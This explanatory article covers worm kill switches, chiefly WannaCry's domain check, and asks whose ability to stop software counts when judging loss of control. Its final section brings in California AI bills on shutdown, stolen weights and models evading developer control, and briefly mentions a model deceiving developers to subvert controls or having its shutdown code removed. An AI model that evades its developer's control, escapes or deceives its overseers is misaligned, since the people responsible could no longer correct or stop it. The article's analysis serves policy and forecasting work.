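# Malware kill switches and halts by outsiders: when does spreading software count as out of control?

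## How worms spread and the ways to stop them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person starting each copy. The name dates from 1982, when John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory gave it to a set of harmless programs that moved around a local network doing maintenance. Worms became notorious in November 1988, when the Morris worm infected several thousand machines and disrupted communication across the Internet (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003, *Internet Quarantine*). A virus spreads more slowly because it sits in a file and waits for somebody to open it, though Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) note in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that the border between the two is blurred.

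Anyone who releases a worm is running code on strangers' machines. The creator may or may not keep a way to stop or remove copies already released. Sometimes outsiders stop a worm from spreading. In May 2017 a security researcher largely stopped WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, by registering a web address that its code tried to contact. People disagree about whether WannaCry was ever out of control because they disagree about whose ability to stop a program counts.

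### The cycle of infection

A typical worm scans for a machine it can attack, exploits a flaw in that machine's software, copies itself across, runs there, and starts scanning again from the new machine. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, worked this way. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that each infected server generated random Internet addresses and tried about 11 of them a second. Most tries failed, but when an address belonged to a vulnerable server, a malformed web request carrying a copy of the worm overran the memory meant to hold it, and the worm began to run without anyone clicking on anything. Other worms spread somewhat differently. The Morris worm found its next victims in existing lists of machines instead of scanning for them, Blaster's exploit made the victim connect back and download the body of the worm separately,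 and some of Nimda's copies sat on a disk until a user logged in or restarted the machine.

The payload is whatever a worm carries besides its spreading routines. Code Red's main payload was meant to flood the White House website with traffic. Many worms have no payload, or one that does not work. Weaver and colleagues point out that these worms can still do real damage, because the scanning alone loads machines and clogs networks.

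A worm's early growth is exponential because each machine it infects goes on to infect others. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to the Code Red data and estimated that, near the start, each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour. Newly infected machines begin scanning at once, so at that rate the number of infected machines doubles roughly every 23 minutes. One infected machine becomes two after 23 minutes, about a thousand after just under four hours, and about 260,000 after seven.

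The doubling cannot last, since the supply of vulnerable machines runs out. If *a* is the share of them already infected and *K* the number that one infected machine can find per hour at the start, the model is

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a).

While *a* is close to zero, the last factor is close to one and growth is exponential. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half the probes that reach a vulnerable machine find one that already has the worm, and growth slows. The real outbreak had this shape. Moore and colleagues, who watched the worm's probes arrive at a large research network, recorded exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC on 19 July, a peak of more than 2,000 new machines a minute, and over 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours. In the worked example, a complete halt after three hours leaves a couple of hundred infected machines, while a halt after seven hours leaves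 about a quarter of a million.

### Three meanings of "stopped"

Code Red also followed a monthly schedule. Each copy scanned for new machines to infect from the 1st to the 19th, attacked the White House's site from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant until the next month. New infections therefore all but ceased at midnight on 19 July, when the payload was due to start, but most of the copies were still in place, so it is debatable whether the worm stopped that night.

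Stopping a worm can mean ending new infections, preventing further harm from the payload, or removing the copies that already exist. Only removing every copy guarantees the other two, and this is hard to achieve and harder to make last. Code Red lived in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, but the restarted server still had the flaw. On 19 July so many machines were scanning that some servers were infected while their owners were installing the patch. Some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept scanning after the date when the worm was programmed to stop. The worm therefore survived until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again, and by midnight Moore and colleagues had counted about 275,000 infected addresses.

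### Who can stop a worm, and by what means

Eight methods cover most of what creators, defenders and owners have tried or proposed.

| Method | Who can use it | New infections | Harm from the payload | Existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in expiry date | The creator, before release | End on the date, where clocks are right | Depends on the design | Usually stay |
| Order from the command server | The operator, or whoever captures the channel | End, if the program accepts such an order | Ends, on the same condition | Go, if the program can delete itself |
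| Kill switch | Anyone able to meet the condition | End for versions that contain the check | Ends if the check comes before the payload | Stay |
| Sinkhole | Defenders who obtain the addresses | Usually continue | Ends where the payload needs fresh orders | Stay |
| Network filtering | Network operators and Internet providers | Fall on the filtered paths | Falls only if the harm crosses the filter | Stay |
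| Patching | The software's maker, then each owner | End on patched machines | Continues on machines already infected | Stay |
| Immunising file | Each owner | Depends on the program | Ends on that machine | Stay |
| Removal by hand | Each owner | Can recur without a patch | Ends on that machine | Go, one machine at a time |

A creator's first chance to stop a worm is to give it an expiry date before releasing it. Code Red II, an unrelated worm of August 2001 that used the same flaw as Code Red, shut itself down on 1 October because its author had written that date into it. An expiry date works without anyone's cooperation or a working connection. But it is a poor substitute for recall, because an author who regrets the release on the second day cannot bring the date forward.

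The closest thing to a full recall is an order from a command server, a machine that an operator uses to send instructions to infected computers. A program that accepts new code can in principle accept an instruction to stop scanning, drop its payload or delete itself. But the operator may not be the creator, and either can lose the ability to send commands. Staniford and colleagues describe early worms that took orders through a chat channel or fetched updates from web pages; defenders soon took down the pages and tracked the channels. They also outline a sturdier design that nobody had yet seen in use. Each copy would keep a list of other copies, pass commands along to them, and obey only commands signed with the author's cryptographic key. Defenders would have no single server to seize, and no outsider could issue the order to stop unless the author had made a mistake in the cryptography.

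Code Red II opened a back door that let anyone with a web browser run commands on an infected machine. Some outsiders set up sites that used the back door to switch off the vulnerable server software and restart the machine. Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, scanned for the same back door to get in. Anyone who finds an unauthenticated control channel can use it to stop a program or to misuse it.

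A kill switch is a condition in a program's code that, when met, makes running copies stop, whether or not the author meant it for that use. If the condition involves a secret, only the author can meet it. If it requires only that a certain web address respond, as WannaCry's did, anyone who notices the address and registers it can meet it. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, remarks that an author who wanted a private switch had much better ways to build one. The switch also stops only copies that check for the condition. Someone can remove that check and release a variant, an altered copy of the malicious program, that the registered address won't stop.

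Defenders routinely registered the addresses that malware contacts well before WannaCry. They point such an address at a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the traffic infected computers would otherwise send to the criminals. Defenders usually target domain names, according to Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022), though they can also redirect Internet routes or feed false entries to malware that communicates from machine to machine. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who registered the WannaCry address, wrote in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he had registered several thousand such names in the previous year. A sinkhole normally shows how many machines are infected and where they are, which helps defenders warn the owners. It can also cut the operator off from those machines. Grooten says it only occasionally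 lets researchers control what the malware does.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows that a sinkhole can cut off a worm's author without cleaning the infected machines. The worm built a botnet, a network of infected machines awaiting orders, and its early versions looked for those orders at 250 newly generated addresses a day. An informal alliance of companies, researchers and domain registries registered or blocked the addresses before the author could use them, and kept up the effort when a later version began generating 50,000 a day. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that members considered keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet their biggest success. They considered the failure to clean the infected machines, millions of which remained, their biggest failure. Blocking the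 author may even have slowed the cleanup. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, an analysis of data from the Conficker sinkholes, found that cleanup seemed slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, and suggests that some Internet providers thought the neutralised botnet was too small a threat to act on.

Network filtering blocks a worm on the path between machines. A router or firewall can drop all traffic from the addresses of known infected machines, or drop any message containing a string of bytes found only in the worm. The address list needs constant additions as the worm spreads, while one good byte pattern catches every copy until somebody rewrites the code. During Code Red, some providers blocked web traffic in both directions, which gave individual networks some protection, but the worm kept spreading elsewhere. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues used simulations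 to show that a filtering system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all Internet paths to contain a realistic worm. No single organisation could filter that many paths, and Moore and colleagues doubted that even such a system would contain the most aggressive designs.

Owners can protect their machines by installing a patch, a correction from the software's maker that closes a flaw. A patch prevents new infections but doesn't necessarily remove a worm already on the machine, and many owners are slow to install it. Microsoft released a patch for Code Red's flaw more than two weeks before the worm appeared, but most infected servers went without it until well into August. The patch for Conficker came out four weeks before the worm, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Partial patching still slows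 an outbreak because random scans find fewer vulnerable machines. When Code Red returned on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected machine initially infected about 0.7 others per hour, down from 1.8, and inferred that more than half the vulnerable servers had been fixed. A direct survey by Moore and colleagues found that only about 32% had been patched before the second outbreak, so filtering and disconnected servers probably account for part of the drop in the infection rate.

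Owners can defend against a few of these programs more easily. NotPetya, which spread through company networks in June 2017 and scrambled their disks, looked in the Windows folder for a file bearing its own name and quit if it found one. Amit Serper of the security firm Cybereason worked out that an empty file called "perfc" would protect a computer. Cybereason called this a kill switch, and the mechanism is close to one, but Colon notes in *Security Researcher Finds Petya “Vaccine”* that each computer needs its own copy of the file. A "perfc" file therefore affected only the machine it was on, whereas a single domain registration changed the behaviour of WannaCry copies around the world.

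Removing a worm by hand also cleans only one machine at a time, and the work involved depends on the worm's design. Restarting a server removed Code Red, but Code Red II survived a restart, and Conficker had several defences against removal. If an owner cleans a machine without patching it, it can be infected again. Many owners never learn that their machines are infected. Moore and colleagues found that the number of active Code Red machines rose and fell with the business day, and suspected that the cause was office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server.

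In most outbreaks, the people who can stop a worm are scattered, and its creator is often not among them. This makes it unclear whether a program is out of control when its creator cannot stop it but a stranger can. Forecasters have to settle this because a question about whether software will escape control by a given date must resolve to yes or no. Unless they specify whose ability to stop the software counts, two people who agree on every fact of an outbreak can still resolve the question in opposite ways.

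## WannaCry: what the kill switch stopped and what it did not

WannaCry is the usual example in arguments about lost control because the researcher who halted it had no part in making it. How much of it he halted depends on when each copy checked whether to continue and how often it checked again.

### One request at start-up

WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, broke into Windows computers through a flaw in the service they use to share files over a network. Its exploit, EternalBlue, reportedly came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole and leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak.

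The exploit planted a back door on the victim's computer, which the attacking machine used to copy over a small program and run it. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a year-end review from the security firm where Marcus Hutchins worked, reconstructs the program's opening lines. The program first requests a page from a fixed web address, a jumble of 41 characters ending in ".com". If the request succeeds, the program exits. If it fails, the program installs itself as a Windows service that starts whenever the computer does. The service looks for new victims on the local network and at random Internet addresses, while a second component unpacks a password-protected archive and runs the encryption software inside it.

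Registering the address could stop a copy of the worm that was about to start, but not one that was already running. Each copy requested the address only when it started, after the worm had already broken into the machine. A copy that got past this check did not repeat it until the next restart, and it could go on scanning for 24 hours. Registering the address also could not recover encrypted files, because that required a private key that only the malware's author held, as Ullrich (2017) explains in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*.

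Some of the harm occurred even before the check ran. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry*, a post from late May 2017, describes tests in which the exploit tended to crash Windows XP machines instead of infecting them. The firm thought WannaCry had probably caused many unexplained crashes of this kind. The program containing the check never ran on those machines, so no reply from the web address could have helped them.

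Ullrich reports that WannaCry also checked the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and would not run if it found a particular entry. The firm Rendition Infosec released a tool that created the entry. Like the "perfc" file for NotPetya, the entry protected only the computer it was on.

### The afternoon of 12 May 2017

All times are in UTC, an hour behind British clocks in May. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security firm, found signs in network logs that WannaCry may have begun spreading on 11 May, according to Bizcommunity's *Evolution of the ransomware*. Firmer evidence starts the next morning. Lee, Mercer and colleagues, of Cisco's Talos research group, report that Cisco's monitoring picked up the first requests for the kill-switch domain at 07:24 and that scanning of their decoy machines rose shortly before 09:00.

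Hutchins was on holiday that week. In his account for MalwareTech, he came home from lunch at about 13:30 and found a threat-sharing platform full of posts about National Health Service systems going down across the country. He got a sample of the malware from another researcher, ran it on a test machine, saw that it requested an unregistered domain, and registered it. The registration cost $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. Salim Neino, the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, told a committee of the US Congress that the team found the domain test at about 14:00 (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). By then WannaCry had been spreading for at least six and a half hours.

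The two accounts differ on what the team knew when it registered the domain. Neino testified that the team had already noticed what looked like an anti-detection mechanism. Hutchins wrote the day after the outbreak that he registered the domain first, as he routinely did with such domains, and learned its function later. His account is the earlier one, and it includes a long stretch of confusion that would make little sense if the team had understood the check from the start.

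While the new registration was still spreading through DNS, Hutchins ran the sample again. It encrypted his dummy files and tried to connect to random addresses. A few seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos asked him for the sample, and then could not get it to do anything. Neither saw why. Hutchins was busy keeping his sinkhole servers running, because a very large botnet he had captured the week before was using up their bandwidth.

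At 17:23 Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would move on to other domains. About five minutes later the employee told him, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite. Hutchins then tested a sample himself. It did nothing while the domain was reachable, but it encrypted the test machine after he changed a setting to make the request fail. If Neino's time is about right, the kill switch had been working for roughly three hours before Hutchins knew that he had triggered it.

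Requests for the domain kept rising after it was registered. Lee and colleagues put the peak nearly ten hours after the first request, or a little after 17:00. This is expected from the design, because machines infected earlier in the day were still scanning and breaking into others, and on each new victim the malware made one request and exited. But the new victims did not infect other machines, so the outbreak stopped doubling.

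### Why the check was there

Security researchers study malware in sandboxes, isolated test environments that imitate an ordinary computer. Some sandboxes answer every web request, even one for a domain that does not exist, to capture the traffic that follows. Malware can detect such a sandbox by requesting a domain its author knows is unregistered. If it gets a reply, it is probably in a sandbox and can exit before anyone sees what it does.

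Hutchins settled on this explanation within a day. Bogdan Botezatu, an analyst at Bitdefender, gave the same one to SecurityWeek. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a later study for the security firm Sophos, Mackenzie considers it the more likely of the two main hypotheses. On this view, the registration made every copy that could reach the domain behave as if it were being studied. Hutchins points to an earlier and less crude version of the check in the Necurs malware, which requests five random domains and exits only if all five return the same address. Registering one of those domains would not have stopped Necurs.

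The other hypothesis is that WannaCry's authors wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread too far. The check would have served that purpose, since it came before both the spreading and the encryption. But anyone could trigger it by registering the domain, which would be a strange way to design a deliberate kill switch. Grooten finds neither explanation satisfactory and raises the same objection to the sandbox one. Malware authors know that researchers quickly register the domains they see malware request, so a single fixed domain was bound to fail as a sandbox test too.

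Other clues do not settle whether the kill switch was meant as a brake or as a check for sandboxes. Lee and colleagues noticed that most of the characters in the domain name lie on the top two letter rows of a keyboard, as if somebody had typed them at random. This suggests that a person made up the name, but it doesn't explain why. According to eSecurity Planet's *WannaCry Ransomware Lives On Despite Kill Switch, Microsoft Patches*, a sample that the firm Cyphort found later requested an address ending in ".test", a suffix under which nobody can register a name. Such an address can still reveal a sandbox that answers every request, but no outsider can register it to stop the malware worldwide. The original authors could have used one if they cared only about sandboxes. Their choice of ".com" is therefore some evidence that they wanted a brake, though carelessness could also explain it.

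The better guess is that the domain check was a failed sandbox test, because carelessness fits the attackers' other conduct. Mackenzie says that they did not monitor ransom payments and offered no tool for recovering files, and Kryptos Logic wrote within two weeks that they had all but abandoned the attack. Only the attackers could confirm this guess, and they have not explained the check. The United States attributed WannaCry to North Korea in December 2017. Whatever the check was for, the attackers could have registered the domain as easily as Hutchins did.

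### What the sinkhole counted

Once the domain pointed to Kryptos Logic's sinkhole, the firm could count the copies that contacted it. Its best-known figures come from the May post. After removing traffic it judged irrelevant, the firm found about 727,000 Internet addresses over roughly two weeks that were probably WannaCry victims. It estimated that the switch had averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The running total in the year-end review was about 900 million. Kryptos Logic's *Introducing Telltale and Addressing the Lingering Wannacry Threat* (2018) gives another monthly figure, and Jamie Hankins, the firm's head of security and threat intelligence research, later released more.

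| Period | Contacts or averted cases | Internet addresses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two weeks from 12 May 2017 | 14–16 million (estimate) | 727,000 | Kryptos Logic |
| First month | Over 60 million | Not given | Neino |
| May to December 2017 | About 900 million | "Millions" | Kryptos Logic |
| March 2018 | About 100 million | 2.7 million | Kryptos Logic |
| One week in December 2018 | Over 17 million | Almost 640,000 | PC Gamer, from Hankins |
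| June 2019 | About 60 million | Not given | Mackenzie, from Hankins |

Kryptos Logic stresses that these cases were successful break-ins, so "averted" is a generous word for them. A newly attacked machine could contact the domain only after the exploit had worked and the attacker's program had started to run. The switch then kept the program from installing itself and encrypting files, but the machine still had the flaw that had let the worm in. The firm warned that the next worm would infect it or already had. In its year-end review, the firm treats the 900 million as the minimum number of times the back door had worked.

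Estimating the number of computers from the number of contacts is much harder. Many machines in an office can share one Internet address, and one home computer can appear under several. Machines infected before the halt contacted the domain at every restart. A halted copy never installed itself, so the same unpatched computer could be broken into and counted repeatedly. The May post describes an organisation with no sign of infection in the first 72 hours and a single infected machine on 18 May. A week later its network had produced close to 150,000 contacts. Kryptos Logic guessed that these came from at least 15,000 machines and in theory as many as 150,000.

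So the 14 to 16 million is not the number of ransom demands the kill switch prevented. It is too high because WannaCry can encrypt a computer's files for ransom only once, however often it breaks in. But it may also be too low, because without the switch each newly infected computer would have gone on to attack others. Nobody can observe which error is larger. Kryptos Logic thought an unchecked WannaCry could have reached tens of millions of systems or more, which is plausible for a worm that was still growing when it was halted. But the firm was also promoting monitoring products built on the same data, so it had some interest in a large number.

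Its estimates of the damage before the halt also differ. In the May post, the firm said the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems, not far from the widely reported 200,000. Three weeks later, Neino told Congress that 1 to 2 million systems might have been affected in those hours. He said the firm had calculated this from the speed of the attack in its sampled data, but did not explain why the figure had grown. Other sources give more support to the lower estimate, including The Hacker News (2017), which reported more than 300,000 infected computers within 72 hours.

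The contacts kept coming for years because some organisations set up new computers from old copies of Windows that lacked the patch, and infected neighbours reached them before they could update. In July 2017 one US cloud provider accounted for 6 million contacts in two days. This explanation requires neighbours that were still scanning, and the firm's posts are not quite consistent about them. The May post says that WannaCry ceases activity whenever it reaches the domain, while the 2018 post says that an infected machine scans for a day after each restart. Both can be true if many infected machines restart on networks where the request to the domain fails. Those machines would scan, and the contacts would come from victims on networks where the request gets through.

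The kill switch also made infections harder to notice, because a machine that WannaCry entered without encrypting anything looked normal to its owner. Kryptos Logic suspected that many organisations did nothing because they had seen no damage. Similarly, the Conficker botnet had stayed large a few years earlier after defenders cut off its author. On 8 and 9 June 2017, Kryptos Logic measured about 275,000 averted attempts at one hospital on the US east coast. Neino thought the hospital very likely still didn't know about them a week later.

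### Keeping the domain alive

This kind of kill switch works only while the address responds. If the sinkhole had gone down, WannaCry would have resumed encrypting files on newly infected machines, and attackers tried to take the sinkhole down. The first used Mirai, a botnet that had knocked several large websites offline in 2016, to flood it with traffic. More floods followed over the weekend from sources that Kryptos Logic could not identify. The firm credits a colleague of Hutchins known as 2sec4u with keeping the servers up through the critical 48 hours. Cloudflare and Amazon offered backup, and by December 2018 Cloudflare was hosting the domain.

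A French company infected by WannaCry gave the police the addresses of all the unknown servers its machines had contacted, and on 13 and 14 May the police seized servers at several hosting providers, according to *Kitten1 and kitten2 compromised (guard/hs/fallback directory)* (Aeris, 2017). Aeris, a volunteer, lost two servers in the raids. Both were relays for Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, and infected computers had contacted them because WannaCry used Tor to reach its operators. The Hacker News, citing Aeris, identifies the company as Renault and reports that police seized six relays belonging to five people.

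Neither account mentions WannaCry's sinkhole, but infected machines contacted it too, so a list drawn up this way could easily have included it. The raided providers also included OVH, which Kryptos Logic thanked for helping it withstand a flood of traffic that same weekend. Hutchins evidently saw the danger, since he thanks Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in his account for helping to make sure that nobody mistook the sinkholes for criminal infrastructure.

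Security staff could also disable the kill switch on their own networks, because they commonly block any domain that malware contacts. Blocking this one would make the request fail, and the program would go ahead and encrypt files. On 15 May, Ullrich advised leaving the domain unblocked and making sure that computers could reach it without a proxy, a server that relays web traffic for a whole organisation. Where they couldn't, he suggested redirecting the domain to a web server inside the network. A reader, Erik van Straten, commented that his Dutch Internet provider had cut him off just because his browser had looked up the domain. An infected customer cut off in the same way would have lost access to the one address that could stop the program.

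A network deliberately cut off from the Internet, as many factories' control systems are, cannot reach the kill switch unless somebody builds an internal one. Isolation makes it harder for WannaCry to get in, but if it does, there is no kill switch to stop it from spreading. The 2018 post also describes how an ordinary office could suffer an outbreak if an infected machine is within reach, at least one computer is unpatched, and a router fails or restarts at the wrong moment. Kryptos Logic wrote the post after news of WannaCry outbreaks at Boeing, Honda and Connecticut state agencies, but did not say whether any of them happened this way. Mackenzie found that an occasional victim was still paying the ransom more than two years after the original outbreak.

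### Copies without the switch

Hutchins warned on 13 May that altered copies could follow, and a Kaspersky user in Russia encountered the first at 01:53 on 14 May. It was WannaCry with two letters of the domain changed, so the original registration did not affect it. The security researcher Matt Suiche says in *WannaCry* (2017) that he needed less than a minute with the sample to find the new domain, which he immediately registered. A third domain turned up the next day, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered it and received about one connection a second.

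It is unclear how far these copies spread. By Suiche's count, his registration had stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries, while Kaspersky had noted only three victims of the same variant. The counts may differ because a sinkhole records connections from every copy that reaches it, while an antivirus company mostly sees infections among its own customers. Kryptos Logic, which had all the traffic to the first domain for comparison, judged that the new domains had received very little. The firm also wondered why anyone would edit the program and leave a working kill switch in it, and thought that whoever did so must have meant researchers to find the new domains.

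Another copy from that Sunday had no working switch. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and Kaspersky passed it to Suiche. He concluded from the layout of the code that its maker had altered the finished program without the source code. Kaspersky also believed that the weekend's variants came from people other than WannaCry's original makers. The copy could still spread, but it could not encrypt anything because the archive that held the encryption software was corrupt. Nobody had yet seen it in the wild, and Suiche expected that the broken archive was a temporary mistake.

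Mackenzie studied the WannaCry attacks that Sophos's software blocked on customers' machines in the last three months of 2018. There were 5.1 million detections, involving 12,481 distinct files. The original WannaCry file accounted for 40 of those detections, so few that he suspected they came from testing. The most common file, with 29% of detections, was the same one that Suiche had examined in May 2017, and the next two were variants of it.

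Sophos obtained 2,725 of the files, which made up 97.8% of the detections. Every one bypassed the kill switch. About half had the domain deleted or altered, and the rest had small edits that made the program continue whatever the result of the request. Every one also contained a corrupt archive because of a mistake by whoever had edited the program, and as a result none of those that Sophos ran encrypted any files. These copies had spread for well over a year, unnoticed because they did no visible damage.

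If the original file had almost vanished by late 2018, it is odd that the sinkholed domain received more than 17 million contacts in one December week. This may be partly because the two firms observed different machines. Sophos sees only computers that run its software, while Kryptos Logic believed that most of its contacts came from neglected machines with outdated antivirus software or none. The edits may also explain some of the contacts. In the files that still contained the original domain, the altered code came after the request, so those copies would have contacted the sinkhole as usual and then ignored the reply. If so, some of the 60 million "detonations" that Hankins said the switch had prevented in June 2019 came from copies that the switch did not stop and that could not have encrypted anything.

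Mackenzie thinks the broken copies may have protected some machines, because the original WannaCry skips any computer that already has a copy. Kryptos Logic read the code differently and reported in its year-end review that the worm attacks any vulnerable machine, whether or not an earlier copy is there. Mackenzie himself warns against relying on this protection, since a machine that can catch the harmless version is open to many worse programs.

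### Which copies stopped, and for how long

How far WannaCry stopped depends on the version and on whether it could reach its domain.

| Copies | New infections | Encryption | Copies in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, domain reachable | Break-ins continued, but new victims did not spread the worm | Stopped on new victims | Stayed |
| Original, domain blocked or out of reach | Continued | Continued | Stayed |
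| Edited to request a different ".com" domain | As for the original, once somebody registered the domain | As for the original | Stayed |
| Edited to omit or ignore the check | Continued | Failed in every sample that Sophos ran | Stayed |

The kill switch succeeded most clearly in preventing encryption. From the afternoon of 12 May, an original copy of WannaCry that arrived on a new machine did not encrypt it if the copy could reach the domain. This protected most of the machines at risk during WannaCry's most dangerous days, and their owners did not have to do anything.

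Whether new infections ended depends partly on the definition of infection. Kryptos Logic counts any machine that WannaCry broke into as infected, and by that standard infections continued by the million. If a machine counts as infected only when the worm installs itself there and attacks others, then the original worm largely stopped infecting machines that could reach the domain. This second definition is more useful for judging whether an outbreak is still growing, though the first matters more to the owner of a machine that the worm has just entered. A forecasting question about "new infections" that doesn't define the term could resolve either way on the same data.

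The kill switch did not remove existing copies of WannaCry. They stayed until somebody cleaned or replaced the computer. Mackenzie points out that a machine infected before its owner patched it would still try to infect others.

The halt also depends on someone keeping the domain registered and responding to requests. Kryptos Logic and its partners did so through at least June 2019, more than two years after the outbreak. Mackenzie believed then that only the domain was preventing a second outbreak. His data suggest that the danger had shrunk, since nearly all the copies Sophos saw could no longer encrypt files. But the original was still circulating in places Sophos could not see, and it would have resumed encrypting files wherever the domain stopped responding.

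## The view that control is lost when the creator cannot recall the software

On the simplest view, creators lose control of released software when they can no longer recall it, that is, stop or remove the copies already running. An outsider who stops those copies limits the damage but does not restore the creators' control. People who hold this view would normally call WannaCry out of control even after Marcus Hutchins halted it by registering its domain, because its creators did not stop it themselves.

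### Definitions that name a responsible party

Several recent definitions of lost control over AI specify who should be in charge and depend on what those people can still do. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things, including "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

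The developer is the model's creator, while the user is usually closer to an operator. The "or" makes it somewhat unclear whether the definition covers cases where only one of them has lost control. If a thief copies a model and directs it without difficulty, the developer has no control over that copy, but the thief, as its user, does. The wording suggests that the developer's loss of control is enough. An outsider's ability to stop the model does not affect whether it meets the definition.

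SB 53 also requires developers to report any "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but it doesn't define loss of control. A natural reading is that here too it means loss of control by the developer and user, though the legislature didn't specify this.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control in terms of the operator. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". A longer version adds returning the system to an earlier safe state, which is close to recall. The creator and operator are the same when a company runs a chatbot it built, but they differ when a criminal buys somebody else's malware.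 The definition therefore supports asking whether a responsible party has lost control more clearly than it supports asking whether the creator has.

The definition also requires that the system first diverge from what somebody authorised, which ordinary worms rarely do. Code Red copied itself much as its author had programmed it to, so a literal reading would exclude it even if its author had no way to recall it.

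### How far California's shutdown rules reached

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a very large model, to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant ending the training and halting the model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, but only those "controlled by a developer". A developer could therefore have complied in full without being able to recall copies that others had downloaded or stolen.

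The looser June 2024 draft limited the derivatives to those the developer controlled but put no such limit on the model itself. Even so, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), assured the open-source community that the duty applied only to "rogue models they themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final wording matches that assurance. A built-in switch would have been hard to enforce anyway, because anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output) can run it on their own machines and remove any shutdown code around it, much as people edited the domain check out of WannaCry.

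The bill addressed lost copies elsewhere, by requiring developers to report safety incidents. They would have had to report theft, "inadvertent release" or "escape of the model weights" if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would not have required them to be able to reverse the loss.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how risky their uses were. SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls a pared-down successor in *California's SB 53*, replaced most of those duties with disclosure. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author had agreed that developers should disclose whether they could promptly shut down copies "owned and controlled by the large developer", though they would not have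 had to keep that ability. The committee left out models with public weights because they "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

SB 53 as enacted does not contain this disclosure. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to mention shutdown there. In a second analysis under the same title, from September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The list includes simpler disclosure requirements but does not specifically mention the shutdown clause.

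Losing the clause matters less to the creator view than it first appears, because the disclosure would have covered copies the developer still controlled, and recall matters most for copies outside the developer's control.

### Why the creator's ability might be the one that counts

One argument for this view is based on responsibility. The creator decides whether to release a program and whether to give it an expiry date, a signed command channel or a private switch. Everyone else can only use what the creator left in the code. Suppose two people release worms that neither can recall, and a stranger finds a flaw in one worm and stops it. Both creators had the same power over their worms, so calling only the other worm out of control would give a careless creator credit for what the stranger did.

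This is a good reason to ask about the creator, but it doesn't prove that a creator who can't recall the software has lost control of it. Responsibility and control are different, since somebody who attacks a hospital with a program that follows every command is responsible for all of the damage but hasn't lost control of the program.

The near-miss argument is stronger. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not, often because of something nobody had planned for. After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the group's point that governments in other fields collect reports of near misses, medical complications and equipment malfunctions. Regulators and industry can then learn from them. Counting a near miss as a success would lose that information.

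A safeguard is something people can rely on in advance, and nobody could have relied on WannaCry's halt. Hutchins did not know at first that he had stopped the worm by registering a domain it contacted, and he could not have registered an address ending in ".test". Researchers routinely bought unregistered domains that malware contacted, so somebody would probably have registered this one soon. But it was luck that buying it stopped the worm, since this would normally have done little more than count infected machines.

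SB 53 names the parties that matter under the creator view, but it covers few near misses. The July 2025 draft treated any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, while the enacted law counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this kind of change as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a developer lost control of a model and a stranger stopped it before anyone was hurt, the clause on loss of control would not require a report. Even if no one is hurt, however, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

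Forecasters have a further reason to watch the creator. If nobody can stop a program, its creator can't either. The creator therefore loses the ability to stop it by the time everyone else has, and may lose it much earlier. A forecasting question that resolves only when nobody can stop the program may resolve too late for the answer to be useful.

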